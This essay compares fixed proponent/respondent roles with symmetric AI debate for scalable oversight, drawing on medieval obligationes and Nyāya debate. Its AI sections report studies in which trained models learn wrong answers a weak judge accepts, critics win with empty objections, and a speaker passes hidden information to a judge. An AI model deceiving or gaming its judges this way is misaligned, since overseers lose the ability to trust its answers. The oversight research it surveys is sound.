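# Fixed proponent and respondent roles versus symmetric AI debate

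## What a role assignment settles, and what counts as a dishonest strategy

In a formal debate, the role assignment is the set of rules that determine who states a claim, who must defend it, who may attack it, the order in which they speak and what each speaker gains by winning. Medieval European logicians and classical Indian philosophers both used assignments in which one party defends a thesis and the other tries to defeat it. Researchers in AI safety took up the same design problem because they want people, or weaker AI models, to be able to judge answers from systems that know more than they do. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) gave both speakers the same task. Two AI agents take turns making short statements, and a human judges which of them gave the most true and useful information. Many later designs give the speakers different tasks.

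Suppose an organiser asks an AI model for a large conference's timetable. The model produces one and says it has no conflicts, but one speaker is scheduled in two rooms at ten on Tuesday. The organiser has a list of a thousand requirements, such as who can speak when and which talk needs which room. Checking any one of them would take a minute, but checking them all would take about seventeen hours, and the organiser has only one evening. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) uses a schedule review of this kind to illustrate how a person can test a claim piece by piece.

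If the model has no opponent, an arrangement AI researchers call consultancy, the organiser can ask it questions but has to guess which of the thousand lines to ask about, guided only by the model whose job is to get the timetable accepted. In a symmetric debate, a second model defends a different timetable and wins only if the organiser picks that one. Pointing to Tuesday at ten would help it win, but so might praising its own timetable, and the organiser now has two long claims to weigh instead of one. In a proposer-critic debate, the second model has no timetable of its own and only assesses the first. The organiser then has the much shorter job of checking an objection against the records, but there is a new risk that the critic may raise groundless objections.

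### Judge, defender, attacker

The organiser is the judge, the person or model who gives the verdict and is usually weaker or less informed than the speakers. Some of the AI literature uses "verifier" for the same position. Judges can lack the speakers' information or their skill. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, asked judges about stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, added tasks in which the judge sees everything the debaters see and lacks only their skill. A speaker can close an information gap by quoting the missing passage but cannot close a skill gap that way, so a protocol that works for judges who lack information may do little for judges who lack skill.

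An experiment on role assignments is also always partly a test of the judge. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 decisions from people on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, and arranged the material so that about half the judges would start from a false belief. Reading a debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while questioning a single consultant left it about the same (51.25% before, 48.75% after). With model judges, the same debates gave mixed results: GPT-5.2 rose from 84.85% to 90.40%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, a drop just short of statistical significance.

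The traditional names for the speakers are misleading. In the medieval exercises called obligationes, the respondent answers for the claim and the opponent attacks it, and in classical Indian debate the vādin defends and the prativādin attacks. In AI writing, "opponent" often just means the other speaker, who may also have an answer to defend. "Proponent" is misleading too, since it suggests the person who puts a sentence forward, and in obligationes that is the opponent. The roles of Alice and Bob also vary between papers. In the 2024 experiments of Kenton and colleagues, they argue for rival answers under the same rules, while in Kenton, Janzer and colleagues' *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Alice writes a solution and Bob attacks it.

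To avoid confusion, this section uses the neutral terms "defender" for the party who must answer for the claim under test and "attacker" for the party whose task is to refute it. In a symmetric debate, each speaker has both roles.

### Five things the rules settle

The burden of proof lies with the side that loses if the exchange ends with nothing settled. In the protocol of Zhang and colleagues, the judge accepts a claim once enough checks have passed, rejects it as soon as one fails, and rejects it by default when the rounds run out, so the defender carries the burden. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes an earlier protocol with the opposite default. The defender reports an estimate for each step of a long computation, and the attacker may abort at any step that looks wrong, in which case the judge examines only that step. If the attacker never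 aborts, the judge takes the last bit of the computation as the answer, so an error that the attacker overlooks stands. In the timetable example, if the organiser gets tired before anything is settled, the first default rejects the timetable and the second accepts it. A symmetric debate usually has no default, because the judge has to pick one of the two answers.

Speakers may also have different moves. Khan's debaters got nearly identical instructions, apart from the answer each had to support. The roles tend to differ much more in provable protocols, which have a mathematical proof that honest play wins. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), the defender breaks a claim into sub-claims. The attacker, who never has to put forward a theory of the subject, either objects that the breakdown is too sensitive to small errors or picks one sub-claim for the next round.

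Whether debaters speak simultaneously or sequentially is a separate matter. In simultaneous turns, neither speaker sees the other's argument for the current round, whereas in sequential turns the second speaker does and gets the last word. The evidence on whether this matters is not settled. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between the two in 2024. Carro and colleagues still avoided sequential turns, citing earlier evidence that they can bias the judge towards the second speaker, and also swapped the order in which the arguments appeared. A critic can't be fully simultaneous in any case, because it needs an answer to criticise.

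A speaker's reward can conflict with its stated task. In the 2026 training experiments of Kenton and colleagues, a judge model votes eight times on each solution. If six votes go to the defender, the defender's reward is 0.75 and the attacker's is 0.25. The attacker therefore gets a higher reward for persuading the judge to reject a solution, even a correct one. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the critic may agree or disagree with the proposed answer, and both speakers can win or lose together, so the critic can simply endorse a correct answer. In much of the literature, including both of the 2024 studies, researchers only prompt models that are already trained, and the "payoff" is just an instruction to win. Such experiments can't show what a model would learn to do for a reward.

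Finally, the rules affect who knows which side is false. With assigned roles, the experimenter tells a speaker which answer to defend, right or wrong, whereas with open roles the speaker chooses. In Kenton and colleagues' study, the answers the debating model itself preferred were right for 88% of questions about a supplied text, 84% of questions without one and 71% of questions with images. The model chose the wrong answers on its own too, so in those cases it was mistaken rather than deceitful. The prover-verifier game, a form of training, is the opposite extreme, because a "sneaky" prover has the job of writing wrong solutions that a verifier will accept. This difference affects whether a flaw is exposed, since only a defender who knows where the flaw is can deliberately steer the conversation away from it.

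A protocol can be symmetric in some of these respects and asymmetric in others. The debate training of Kenton and colleagues gives the speakers different moves and a fixed order, with the solution first, but their payoffs mirror each other exactly and a single model learns both roles. Even so, in preliminary runs without a word limit, the attacker's critiques grew longer until it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. The researchers restored the balance with an unequal rule, capping critiques at up to 150 words while leaving the defender's solution uncapped.

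Debaters who follow the same rules can still differ in how persuasive they are. Khan and colleagues gave their debaters the same text and nearly the same prompts, yet a given model was more persuasive when it defended the correct answer. Supporters of debate hope for this advantage. But debaters can also differ in ability, and identical rules do nothing to correct for that when the abler one has the wrong answer.

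### Five dishonest strategies

A strategy counts as dishonest, regardless of intent, if it can win a verdict that the facts do not support. Intent is excluded because a judge usually can't tell whether a wrong argument is a lie or a mistake. Five such strategies recur under the different role assignments.

A defender may contradict itself without anyone noticing. For example, when asked about a speaker's availability on Monday, it might answer that she arrives on Tuesday at noon. Asked about Tuesday an hour later, it might answer that she is free all day. Each answer would seem acceptable on its own, so the judge or another party has to remember the first answer to notice the contradiction.

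Evading the question is a cruder strategy, but it often works. For example, the organiser asks who is in Room 4 at ten, and the reply is about the quality of the scheduling software or what "conflict" means. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier study of human consultancies in which consultants caused many of the judges' errors by obscuring the relevant evidence.

Hiding a flaw inside a long or finely divided argument takes more work and is much harder to answer. Li and colleagues give the example of a claim that holds if most of 99 published papers support it, where the defender maintains that exactly 50 of them do. If even one of the 50 is wrong, the majority is lost. Each paper looks fine on its own, so the attacker has to check them all. This is an example of what AI researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem, where one debater can easily produce a bad argument that the other cannot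 easily refute.

A fluent wrong solution can be short and direct and still win the judge's approval, because it reads like a correct one and the judge doesn't find the step that fails. When Kenton and colleagues trained a model on a weaker judge's verdicts with no attacker present, the judge's approval kept rising while the share of correct answers fell, because the model had learned to produce wrong answers that this judge accepts.

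The attacker can also be dishonest, by raising empty objections that identify no real fault but may still persuade the judge. For example, a critic that finds nothing wrong with a sound timetable can still list a dozen "concerns" about tight room changes. The clearest case so far is the runaway critiques in the training experiments, which came from a protocol meant to keep the defender honest.

Some manipulation falls outside all five. Holland and colleagues show that a speaker can make acceptably accurate reports and win a debate it deserves to win, while using its choice among such reports to pass the judge information about a different question. The verdict is right, so the strategy isn't dishonest by the definition above, although the judge may not want the extra information.

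### Wrong verdicts and guarantees

A false acceptance is a verdict for a wrong answer, as when the organiser approves the timetable with the double booking. A false rejection is a verdict against a right answer, as when the organiser misreads a line and rejects a timetable that had no clash. Elasky and colleagues argue that false acceptances do more damage in training because they teach a model that flawed reasoning is rewarded, whereas false rejections only withhold a reward from good work. That seems right when false rejections are occasional. But if empty objections win nearly every time, correct answers go unrewarded just as incorrect ones do, and the defender has no reason to prefer the correct ones.

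Error rates describe what happened with particular speakers. Completeness and soundness are stronger because they cover every strategy the other side might try. A protocol is complete if a correct claim can always be defended successfully. If the timetable has no double bookings, an honest defender who can point to the right record gets it approved, whatever the attacker raises. A protocol is sound if no strategy gets an incorrect claim accepted, except with small probability. If the timetable has a double booking, the defender can't get it approved unless the checks happen to miss the error. A low rate of false acceptance in an experiment doesn't establish soundness, because the debaters may have missed a strategy that would have worked.

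Zhang and colleagues show that the two properties are in tension, because each extra check makes the judge more likely to catch a false claim but also more likely to reject a true one. In the timetable example, suppose one of a thousand requirements is broken and the organiser checks requirements at random. The organiser must check 950 of them to reduce the chance of missing the broken one to 5%. If the organiser also wrongly flags one satisfied requirement in a hundred and rejects the timetable after a single failed check, a timetable with no conflicts would pass all 950 checks less than once in ten thousand tries.

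An attacker who knows about the flaw on Tuesday at ten reduces the number of checks from 950 to one. That saving is much of the reason to have an attacker, and it disappears when the attacker can't find the flaw either. The proofs also don't cover every weakness in the judge. Li and colleagues model human judgment as an oracle, meaning they take the judge's answer to each small question as given. If the judge gets a small question wrong because the wrong answer reads well, the verdict is false even though the guarantee holds.

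## Obligationes: a respondent bound to stay consistent

In a medieval obligatio, the opponent puts forward sentences one at a time, and the respondent must grant, deny or doubt each one according to rules both know beforehand. Neither has to persuade a judge. Uckelman (2012), in *Interactive Logic in the Middle Ages*, points out that in positio, the kind that medieval and modern writers discuss most, the rules leave the respondent exactly one correct answer at every step. Eloquence can't help him, and anyone who follows the logic and knows the relevant facts can check his answers afterwards.

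Treatises on obligationes run from the early thirteenth century to the early fifteenth, and undergraduates studied the subject as part of logic. Around 1302, Walter Burley, a master of arts at Oxford, wrote the treatise that historians treat as standard. He distinguishes six kinds of obligatio. In positio the respondent must uphold a sentence as true, in depositio he must uphold it as false, and in dubitatio he must keep doubting it even if he knows whether it is true.

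### A positio from start to finish

A positio begins when the opponent says something like "I posit that you are in Rome" to a respondent who is in Oxford. This first sentence, the positum, is normally false, because upholding a true sentence would be a dull exercise. The respondent may refuse it, and then there is no game. In the ordinary form, he should accept only a positum that could be true. Once he says "I admit it", he has to uphold it until the end, rather like an AI debater whom the experimenter has told to defend a wrong answer.

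The opponent then proposes any sentences he likes, in any order. The respondent grants, denies or doubts each one, and doubting a sentence commits him to nothing. The opponent finishes by saying "cedat tempus", or "time's up". In William of Ockham's account, from around 1323, whether the respondent answered well is assessed only after this, and Ockham doesn't specify who assesses it. Read (2009) explains in *Obligations and Disputations* that the game can also end early, when the respondent grants a contradiction or both grants and denies the same sentence.

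Burley's rules for the answers, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Theories of Obligationes* sets them out, come to four:

- The respondent must grant the positum whenever the opponent puts it forward.
- He must grant everything that follows from the positum, either alone or together with sentences he has already granted and the opposites of sentences he has already correctly denied (and knows to be such).
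- He must deny everything incompatible with the positum, either alone or together with those same earlier answers.
- Any other sentence is irrelevant, and he must answer it according to "its own quality". He grants it if he knows it is true, denies it if he knows it is false, and doubts it if he doesn't know.

"Irrelevant" here means only that neither a sentence nor its negation follows from what the respondent has accepted so far. Even a sentence about his own location can therefore be irrelevant.

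An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Theories of Obligationes* notes that a respondent who follows these rules never has to grant an inconsistent set of sentences. He starts from a positum that could be true. Granting a sentence that follows from his earlier answers adds nothing new to them, and neither does denying a sentence that conflicts with them. If neither the sentence nor its opposite follows, he can add either one without contradiction. He therefore always has a consistent answer to whatever the opponent proposes, and his difficulty is finding it.

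Burley takes his description of the two roles almost word for word from Aristotle's *Topics*. The opponent tries to make the respondent grant impossible things that the positum doesn't require him to grant. The respondent tries to uphold the positum so that any impossibility seems to come from it and not from him. The rules constrain the respondent at every step and barely constrain the opponent. But the opponent bears the burden of proof, because the respondent succeeds if time runs out before a contradiction appears.

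### From Rome to the bishop

In the best-known example, the opponent uses one false sentence to make the respondent grant another. The respondent is in Oxford and isn't a bishop, and he has admitted the positum "You are in Rome". The opponent proposes "You are not in Rome or you are a bishop". This sentence is irrelevant because it neither follows from the positum nor conflicts with it, since the respondent could be a bishop in Rome. It is also true, because he isn't in Rome, so he has to grant it. The opponent then proposes "You are a bishop". The positum rules out the first half of the sentence he just granted, so the second half follows, and he has to grant that he is a bishop.

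The trick works for any false positum and any other falsehood that could be true along with it. The opponent proposes "either the positum is false or this other sentence is true", which the respondent grants because the positum is in fact false. The opponent then proposes the other sentence, which the respondent must now grant. If that sentence contradicted the positum, the "either... or" sentence would contradict it too, and the respondent would have to deny it. Burley knew the trick and stated it as a useful rule. It didn't trouble him, since the exercise concerned the logical relations between sentences and he drew no conclusions from it about the facts.

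Richard Kilvington, another English logician, was less happy with it. In his *Sophismata*, a collection of logical puzzles from about 1325, he gives a version whose middle step concerns truth values. The positum is again "You are in Rome", and the opponent proposes that "you are in Rome" and "you are a bishop" are similar in truth value. Both are false, so under Burley's rules the respondent would have to grant this. But he is also upholding "you are in Rome" as true, so it seems that "you are a bishop" must be true as well.

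Kilvington thought the respondent should answer as he would if he really were in Rome. One of the two sentences would then be true and the other false, so he should deny that they match, and he doesn't have to grant that he is a bishop. Kilvington also suggested that the respondent could grant that the two sentences match and still deny being a bishop, because the proposed sentence only mentions the words "you are in Rome" and "you are a bishop", and those words might have meant something else. An anonymous treatise called *De arte obligatoria*, probably from the 1330s, developed the first suggestion into a full set of rules for answering according to what would be true if the positum were true, but later authors didn't adopt them.

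### Why the order matters, and what Swyneshed changed

Suppose the opponent in the first version reverses the order of his two questions. He begins with "You are a bishop". This is irrelevant because nothing connects it with being in Rome, and the respondent denies it because he knows it is false. The opponent then proposes "You are not in Rome or you are a bishop". The respondent has accepted that he is in Rome and denied that he is a bishop, so this conflicts with his answers and he must deny it too. Both answers have changed, although the positum and the respondent's knowledge are the same as before.

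The same sentence can get different answers within one game. In Burley's *Obligations*, the opponent posits "the king is sitting or you are running" to a respondent who isn't running and doesn't know what the king is doing. When asked whether the king is sitting, the respondent doubts it. When asked whether he himself is running, he denies it. If the opponent then asks about the king again, the respondent must grant that the king is sitting, because this follows from the positum and his denial, even though he has learned nothing new about the king.

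Roger Swyneshed, who wrote between 1330 and 1335, disliked both results. He kept the rules for granting and denying but changed the test of relevance, so that a sentence is relevant only if it follows from or conflicts with the positum itself, regardless of earlier answers. The order of the questions then makes no difference, and the respondent no longer has to remember what he has said. The table shows the answers to one sequence of questions under both sets of rules, for a respondent in Oxford who isn't a bishop and has admitted "You are in Rome".

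| Sentence proposed | Burley | Swyneshed |
|---|---|---|
| You are not in Rome or you are a bishop. | Grant | Grant |
| You are a bishop. | Grant | Deny |
| You are in Rome and you are not a bishop. | Deny | Deny |
| You are not a bishop. | Deny | Grant |
| You are in Rome. | Grant | Grant |

Swyneshed's respondent grants "You are in Rome" because it is the positum and "You are not a bishop" because it is irrelevant and true. But he denies their conjunction. It doesn't follow from the positum alone, so he has to judge it by the facts, and he isn't in Rome. He can also grant a disjunction while denying both of its halves. Swyneshed accepted these consequences, and wrote that "three incompatible propositions must be granted, and four, and so on".

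The contradictions in Swyneshed's version can be partly defended, because each contradictory set mixes answers that depend on the positum with answers that depend on the facts, and the answers within either group are consistent. Uckelman makes a different complaint, that Swyneshed's version hardly needs an opponent. The opponent could write out his list of sentences in advance and leave, whereas Burley's opponent listens to each answer before choosing the next sentence. Robert Fland, writing a little later, called the two approaches the old and the new response and told respondents to use whichever they liked. By the end of the fourteenth century most authors were following Burley.

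### What the opponent can expose

One of the two kinds of failure that a good opponent can bring out in Burley's examples is a mistake by the respondent. In one example, the positum is "You are running or you are an ass". The opponent proposes "You are running", which looks false and irrelevant, and a careless respondent denies it. The opponent then proposes "You are an ass", and the respondent must either grant something impossible or deny what follows from his own answers. Burley's solution is that the respondent should have granted that he was running from the start, because he cannot be an ass and the positum therefore commits him to running.

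The other is a defect in the positum itself. Burley lets A stand for "you respond to a falsehood" and B for "you respond only to A", and the opponent posits that A and B are both true. If the respondent is responding to a falsehood, and only to A, then A is false, which contradicts the positum. However skilled he is, the respondent can't stay consistent, and Burley says he should have refused the positum. The opponent has shown that the positum, which seemed possible, is impossible.

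The opponent can't defeat a claim merely because it is false. The respondent has no duty to tell the truth about the positum or anything his answers commit him to, so he can uphold a false positum that could have been true under any line of questioning if he makes no mistakes. In terms of the two guarantees introduced earlier, Burley's game is complete for the claim that the positum is possible, since a possible positum can always be upheld. It isn't sound even for that claim, because the opponent may fail to find a hidden contradiction before he calls time. The game offers no protection for the claim that the positum is true.

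Suppose a model plays respondent in the case of the double-booked conference speaker and has to uphold the positum "No speaker is in two rooms at once". The organiser proposes that she is in Room 4 at ten on Tuesday. The sentence is irrelevant and matches the timetable, so the model grants it. The organiser then proposes that she is in Room 2 at ten on Tuesday. This also matches the timetable, but it conflicts with the positum and the previous answer, so Burley's rules require the model to deny it. If the organiser had asked about Room 2 first, the model would have had to deny Room 4. Its answers are consistent in either order, so they don't reveal the clash. The organiser can find it only by comparing the denial with the timetable, a check on the facts that the game doesn't include.

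Swyneshed's rules do better on this example. The model would have to grant both that she is in Room 4 and that she is in Room 2, because neither sentence bears on the positum taken alone. The organiser would then have three answers that can't all be true, and would have the evidence of the double booking. Swyneshed didn't count this inconsistency as a defeat for the respondent, and his purpose was quite different. But his rules keep the false claim from affecting the other answers, which anyone using the game to test claims would probably want.

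Both versions depend on the respondent being honest about irrelevant sentences. The opponent can easily check this in the medieval examples, which are mostly about things he can see, such as whether the respondent is sitting or running. Dutilh Novaes (2005), in *Medieval obligationes as logical games of consistency maintenance*, has the respondent answer irrelevant sentences from a "common set of beliefs". If an AI system lies about an irrelevant sentence that its judge can't check, the judge can enforce only consistency.

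The game works better against some other dishonest strategies. A respondent who contradicts an earlier answer loses as soon as the opponent points out the conflict. Evasion doesn't work well either, because the respondent can't change the subject and may doubt a sentence only when he doesn't know the answer. Uckelman notes that without this second requirement he could stay consistent forever by answering "I doubt it" to everything after the positum. An opponent who raises empty objections gains little, since a pointless sentence still has a correct answer and there is no audience to impress. But the opponent can still propose so many sentences that the respondent forgets what he has granted, a tactic Aristotle had already recommended to questioners.

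All this comes from the rules and worked examples in the treatises. Read observes that no record of an actual disputation survives, so nobody knows how often real respondents made mistakes or which tactics their opponents found most effective.

### What the disputations were for

Historians still disagree about why people played this game, since the two sides have no real dispute and learn nothing about Rome. In *Obligationes as Formal Dialogue Systems*, Uckelman calls the purpose "stubbornly unclear".

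The simplest explanation of obligationes is that they were training. Read takes this view, as did Romuald Green, Charles Hamblin, Jennifer Ashworth and others before him. He relies on the longest surviving medieval statement of their purpose, in *De arte obligatoria*, which says that the art teaches the respondent to pay attention to what he has granted and denied, so that he doesn't grant two incompatible things. *De arte obligatoria* compares him to a liar, who needs a good memory to make claims without contradicting himself. A student who mastered the exercise would also have learned how to keep a false story consistent, though the author probably didn't intend that implication.

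Paul Vincent Spade argued instead that positio was counterfactual reasoning about what would be the case if the positum were true and everything else stayed as close to reality as possible. That would explain why the respondent answers irrelevant sentences according to the actual facts, which is otherwise puzzling. Positio also has formal similarities with modern theories of counterfactuals. In both, for instance, adding a condition to the starting assumption can overturn a conclusion.

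The bishop example is the main difficulty for Spade's reading. If being in Rome could make the respondent a bishop, or anything else that a person in Rome might be, the method would be useless for working out what would happen if he were there. The rules also make some answers depend on what the respondent knows, which has no bearing on what would happen in Rome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Medieval Theories of Obligationes* add that no disputation in this literature ends by concluding that something else would be true if the positum were true. They suggest "thought experiments" as a better description. Uckelman objects to both descriptions because one person can reason counterfactually or run a thought experiment alone, so neither explains why there have to be two players. Kilvington's rules fit Spade's account, but they were a minority position.

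Dutilh Novaes reads the disputations as games of consistency maintenance. The respondent loses if he concedes a contradictory set of sentences, and the opponent loses if the respondent stays consistent until time is up. Chris Martin held a similar view. Read lists Mikko Yrjönsuuri under thought experiments, but the older encyclopedia entry cites Yrjönsuuri's 2009 work alongside Dutilh Novaes's for the idea that the respondent's task is to stay committed to consistency throughout the dialogue. Yrjönsuuri also thought that medieval authors generally rejected counterfactual reasoning as a basis for the rules, and that this was one reason Kilvington had so few followers. The consistency reading fits Burley very well but fits Swyneshed badly, because Swyneshed allowed the whole set of answers to become inconsistent and still counted the respondent as having answered correctly.

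Uckelman accepts that all versions of obligationes aim at some level of consistency, and treats them as a framework for dialogues in which changing the rules produces different kinds of exchange. She argues that this makes them useful to computer scientists as a type of dialogue for checking whether a set of claims is consistent, a type the usual classifications had left out.

The training and consistency readings seem compatible, since the training reading is about why students played and the consistency reading is about what counted as playing well. Neither gives any reason to think that medieval logicians expected to learn from the game whether the positum was true, and they nearly always knew that it was false.

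### A language model as opponent

Allen (2026), in *Elenchus*, describes a program that borrows the two roles to help experts set out what they know in a form that software can reason with. A language model is the opponent and a human expert is the respondent. Unlike the medieval respondent, the expert supplies the starting claims, which he or she actually believes, and may withdraw them. When the model detects a possible conflict among the expert's claims and denials, it proposes a "tension", and the expert can retract a claim, refine it, or reject the objection. If the expert agrees that there was a conflict, the program records the inference behind it.

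So experts are again expected to tell the truth, and their aim is no longer to hold out until time is up. An expert who gives up a bad claim has used the program as intended, whereas a medieval respondent who gave up his positum had failed.

Allen tried it in a single session with one expert, who had helped edit PROV-O, the standard under discussion. PROV-O is a vocabulary for recording where data comes from and who is responsible for it. The model extracted ten commitments from a 350-word passage of the specification, then raised seven challenges, such as whether a thing with "fixed aspects" can change. By the end there were nineteen commitments, nine accepted inferences and no unresolved tensions. The expert had withdrawn one claim made during the session, that a single relation was enough to identify the same thing across different contexts, after the model's challenges brought up more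 expressive relations.

Six of the seven challenges matched design problems that the standard's developers had faced, according to a later study of their emails, meetings and issue lists. This is good evidence that a model can ask an expert sensible questions about a short technical text. It is unclear how much more this shows, because the developers' debates had been public for years and the model may have been trained on them.

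Allen calls the session an illustration rather than an evaluation, and says it didn't test whether the program can find tensions the expert hadn't already thought of. He didn't compare the program with other ways of drawing out expert knowledge or check whether two experts would end up with similar results, and the session didn't include a dishonest respondent. The expert has the last word on every challenge, which is a sensible protection against a model that reports conflicts that don't exist, but it would let someone defending a false claim reject every objection to it. The model can also miss a conflict, in which case the expert is never asked about it and the omission goes unnoticed. Allen has no remedy for this yet.

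## Indian debate: must the attacker defend a rival thesis?

In classical Indian debate, the defender normally believes his thesis and has to prove it, and either speaker can lose by committing a fault from a known list. In medieval obligationes, the respondent proved nothing, and no rule penalised his opponent for a bad question. Medieval writers on obligationes also took for granted that a person can attack a thesis without having one of his own, but Indian theorists disagreed among themselves about whether this is possible.

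The main rules come from the *Nyāya-sūtra*, a manual of logic and debate from around the first or second century. It consists of very short statements, or sūtras, which scholars of the Nyāya school, the Naiyāyikas, explained in commentaries for more than a thousand years. The most useful commentary here is Vātsyāyana's *Nyaya-Bhasya*, from the fourth or fifth century, which Ganganatha Jha translated into English. The speaker who proposes the thesis is called the vādin, and his opponent is called the prativādin.

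### Three kinds of debate

Sūtras 1.2.1–3 define three kinds of debate. In vāda, or discussion, the speakers take opposite positions on a question, such as whether there is a soul. Each supports his own position and criticises the other's, using accepted sources of knowledge such as perception and inference. Jalpa, or disputation, is the same, except that the speakers may also use tricks. Vitaṇḍā is jalpa in which the attacker doesn't try to establish a position of his own. *The Pragma-Dialectics of Dispassionate Discourse* (Keating 2021) sets out the differences roughly as follows, where p is the thesis.

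| Kind of debate | Vādin | Prativādin | Permitted means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vāda | Claims p | Claims not-p | Rational only |
| Jalpa | Claims p | Claims not-p | Rational and irrational |
| Vitaṇḍā | Claims p | Only criticises p | Rational and irrational |

The English names are unreliable. Vidyabhusana (1913), in *The Nyaya-Sutras*, calls jalpa "wrangling" and vitaṇḍā "cavil", whereas Jha and Keating use "wrangling" for vitaṇḍā.

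One of the permitted tricks is chala, which means attacking something the other speaker didn't mean. In Vidyabhusana's example, a man says that a boy has a "nava" blanket, meaning a new one. His opponent takes "nava" in its other sense, "nine", and objects that the boy has only one blanket. Another permitted trick is jāti, an objection that relies on a superficial likeness. If someone argues that the soul is inactive because it is everywhere, like ether, his opponent may ask why it isn't active like a pot, which it also resembles in some respect.

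The speakers are called vādin and prativādin in all three kinds of debate, but their burdens vary. In vāda and jalpa, the vādin must prove p and the prativādin must prove not-p, so each both defends and attacks, as in symmetric AI debate. One difference is that p and not-p can't both be false, whereas two rival conference timetables can both contain a double booking. Only vitaṇḍā gives the speakers unequal burdens, and it is the closest of the three to proposer-critic debate.

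### The defender's proof

A speaker who defends a thesis has to state his proof in five parts. The standard example concerns a hill with smoke rising from it:

1. Thesis: there is fire on the hill.
2. Reason: because there is smoke on it.
3. Example: wherever there is smoke there is fire, as in a kitchen.
4. Application: there is smoke like that on this hill.
5. Conclusion: therefore there is fire on the hill.

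The example is the most important part of the argument. It states the general rule connecting the reason to the thesis and gives a case both sides already accept, so an attacker knows exactly what to test.

Suppose a model defends its timetable with this argument: the timetable has no clashes because the scheduling software checked it, and whatever the software checks has no clashes, like last year's timetable. An attacker replies that the software also checked the spring timetable, which did have a clash. Naiyāyikas would call the model's reason inconclusive because it applies to timetables with clashes as well as to those without.

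In vitaṇḍā the attacker can stop once he has refuted the proof. In vāda or jalpa he must also show that this timetable has a clash, which he can do by pointing to the speaker booked in two rooms at ten on Tuesday. The extra burden gives him a reason to look for a clash, which is what the organiser most needs to know about. But if he knows only that the software is unreliable, he can't support his thesis, even though his objection is good.

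A speaker loses if their proof lacks one of its five necessary parts or includes a superfluous reason or example. Vātsyāyana applies the rule against extra material only when the speakers have agreed to say no more than they need. Vācaspati Miśra, a tenth-century commentator whom Keating quotes, explains that a listener whose mind is cluttered with extra reasons can't understand the truth. A limit like this makes it harder to hide a flaw inside a long argument, but it doesn't help if the flaw is in one of the five parts.

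### How a defender loses

The *Nyāya-sūtra* lists twenty-two points of defeat (nigrahasthāna), and several of them concern a defender who changes his thesis under pressure. Vātsyāyana illustrates them with the argument that sound is not eternal because the senses perceive it, like a jar. The opponent objects that the senses also perceive universals, such as the nature that all jars share, and universals are eternal. The defender can now lose in at least three ways:

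- He replies that in that case the jar may be eternal too. This gives up his own example, and the thesis with it.
- He points out that sound, like the jar and unlike a universal, isn't present everywhere. That is a new thesis, and it doesn't prove the old one.
- He asks, "Who says that sound is non-eternal?"

The Buddhist philosopher Dharmakīrti (seventh century) thought retraction didn't need a penalty of its own, because the objection about universals had already defeated the speaker. A Nyāya commentary called the *Tātparya* replies that the speaker retracts to escape before his opponent can press that objection.

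A related rule penalises a speaker who qualifies his reason after the other side has objected to it. This applies to people who keep rewriting an argument to avoid losing, but also to anyone who has learned something from the objection. Allen's program treats the same behaviour as a success.

Irrelevance also counts as a defeat. In Vātsyāyana's example, a speaker arguing that sound is eternal realises that his reason (hetu) is no good, so he starts explaining that "hetu" is a verbal noun, which root and suffix it comes from, and how nouns differ from verbs and prepositions. A speaker also loses if neither the audience nor his opponent can understand him after three attempts. Vātsyāyana assumes that such a speaker is being obscure on purpose to hide a weak argument. A speaker can also lose by evasion, when he says that he has work to do and will carry on later. The rules treat his departure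 as the end of the debate.

A speaker fails to reply if he can't restate the other side's argument after hearing it three times, doesn't understand it, or has no answer to it. Jha's translation applies the rule about restating to the "First Party", while Vidyabhusana calls the fault "silence" and applies it to the opponent. Vātsyāyana justifies the rule by saying that nobody can argue against a position he can't restate, a reason that applies to both sides.

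Anyone following the argument can see most of these faults, so the rules work well against evasion and against defenders who contradict themselves. They work less well against a fluent but wrong proof, because the last point of defeat covers fallacious reasons only if someone notices the fallacy. Vātsyāyana also accepts that the points of defeat can apply to someone defending a true doctrine. A speaker who forgets the right answer still loses the contest.

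The rules of vāda are more lenient. Jayanta Bhaṭṭa, a ninth-century Kashmiri philosopher, held that in a search for truth, one side's momentary embarrassment is no reason to declare the other the winner. Accidental errors still need pointing out, so that both sides can get the matter right, but the discussion goes on. In the eleventh century, Udayana sorted all twenty-two points of defeat by how they apply to vāda. Six can't arise there, seven can arise but nobody should raise them, seven are worth pointing out, and only the remaining two end the debate.

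### Two penalties for an attacker

An attacker in vitaṇḍā has no thesis to defend, so it is less obvious how he could be defeated. Two of the twenty-two points concern how a speaker deals with the other side's faults, and they apply equally to him. They are sūtras 5.2.21 and 5.2.22 in Jha's translation, and 5.2.22 and 5.2.23 in Vidyabhusana's, which divides the earlier sūtras on repetition differently. The two translations agree on what the rules are.

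The first is "overlooking the censurable". A speaker is defeated if he fails to charge his opponent with a point of defeat the opponent has committed. This is hard to enforce, because the opponent would have to admit his own fault to complain that the speaker missed it. The *Nyaya-Bhasya* therefore leaves the matter to the audience, who can point it out when asked, "Who is defeated?" Vidyabhusana's explanation puts the duty to censure on the audience from the start, and adds that an audience that fails in this duty deserves rebuke too.

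The second is "censuring the non-censurable", which means charging the other side with a point of defeat that it hasn't committed. Vātsyāyana says that this happens when a speaker misunderstands what the points of defeat are, so he can lose without meaning to deceive anyone. The *Tātparya* distinguishes this fault from having no answer, because here the speaker does say something, but it isn't an answer. It also puts every jāti under this heading, which helps explain how the rules can permit a trick in jalpa and vitaṇḍā and still list it as a fault. A speaker may try one, but he loses if his opponent identifies it.

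In theory, the two penalties together give an attacker good incentives. If the defender's proof is sound, the attacker loses whether he invents a fault or has nothing to say. If the proof has a real fault, he wins only if he names it. He therefore does best by reporting every real fault and no others. Some AI critics, by contrast, have won by raising empty objections.

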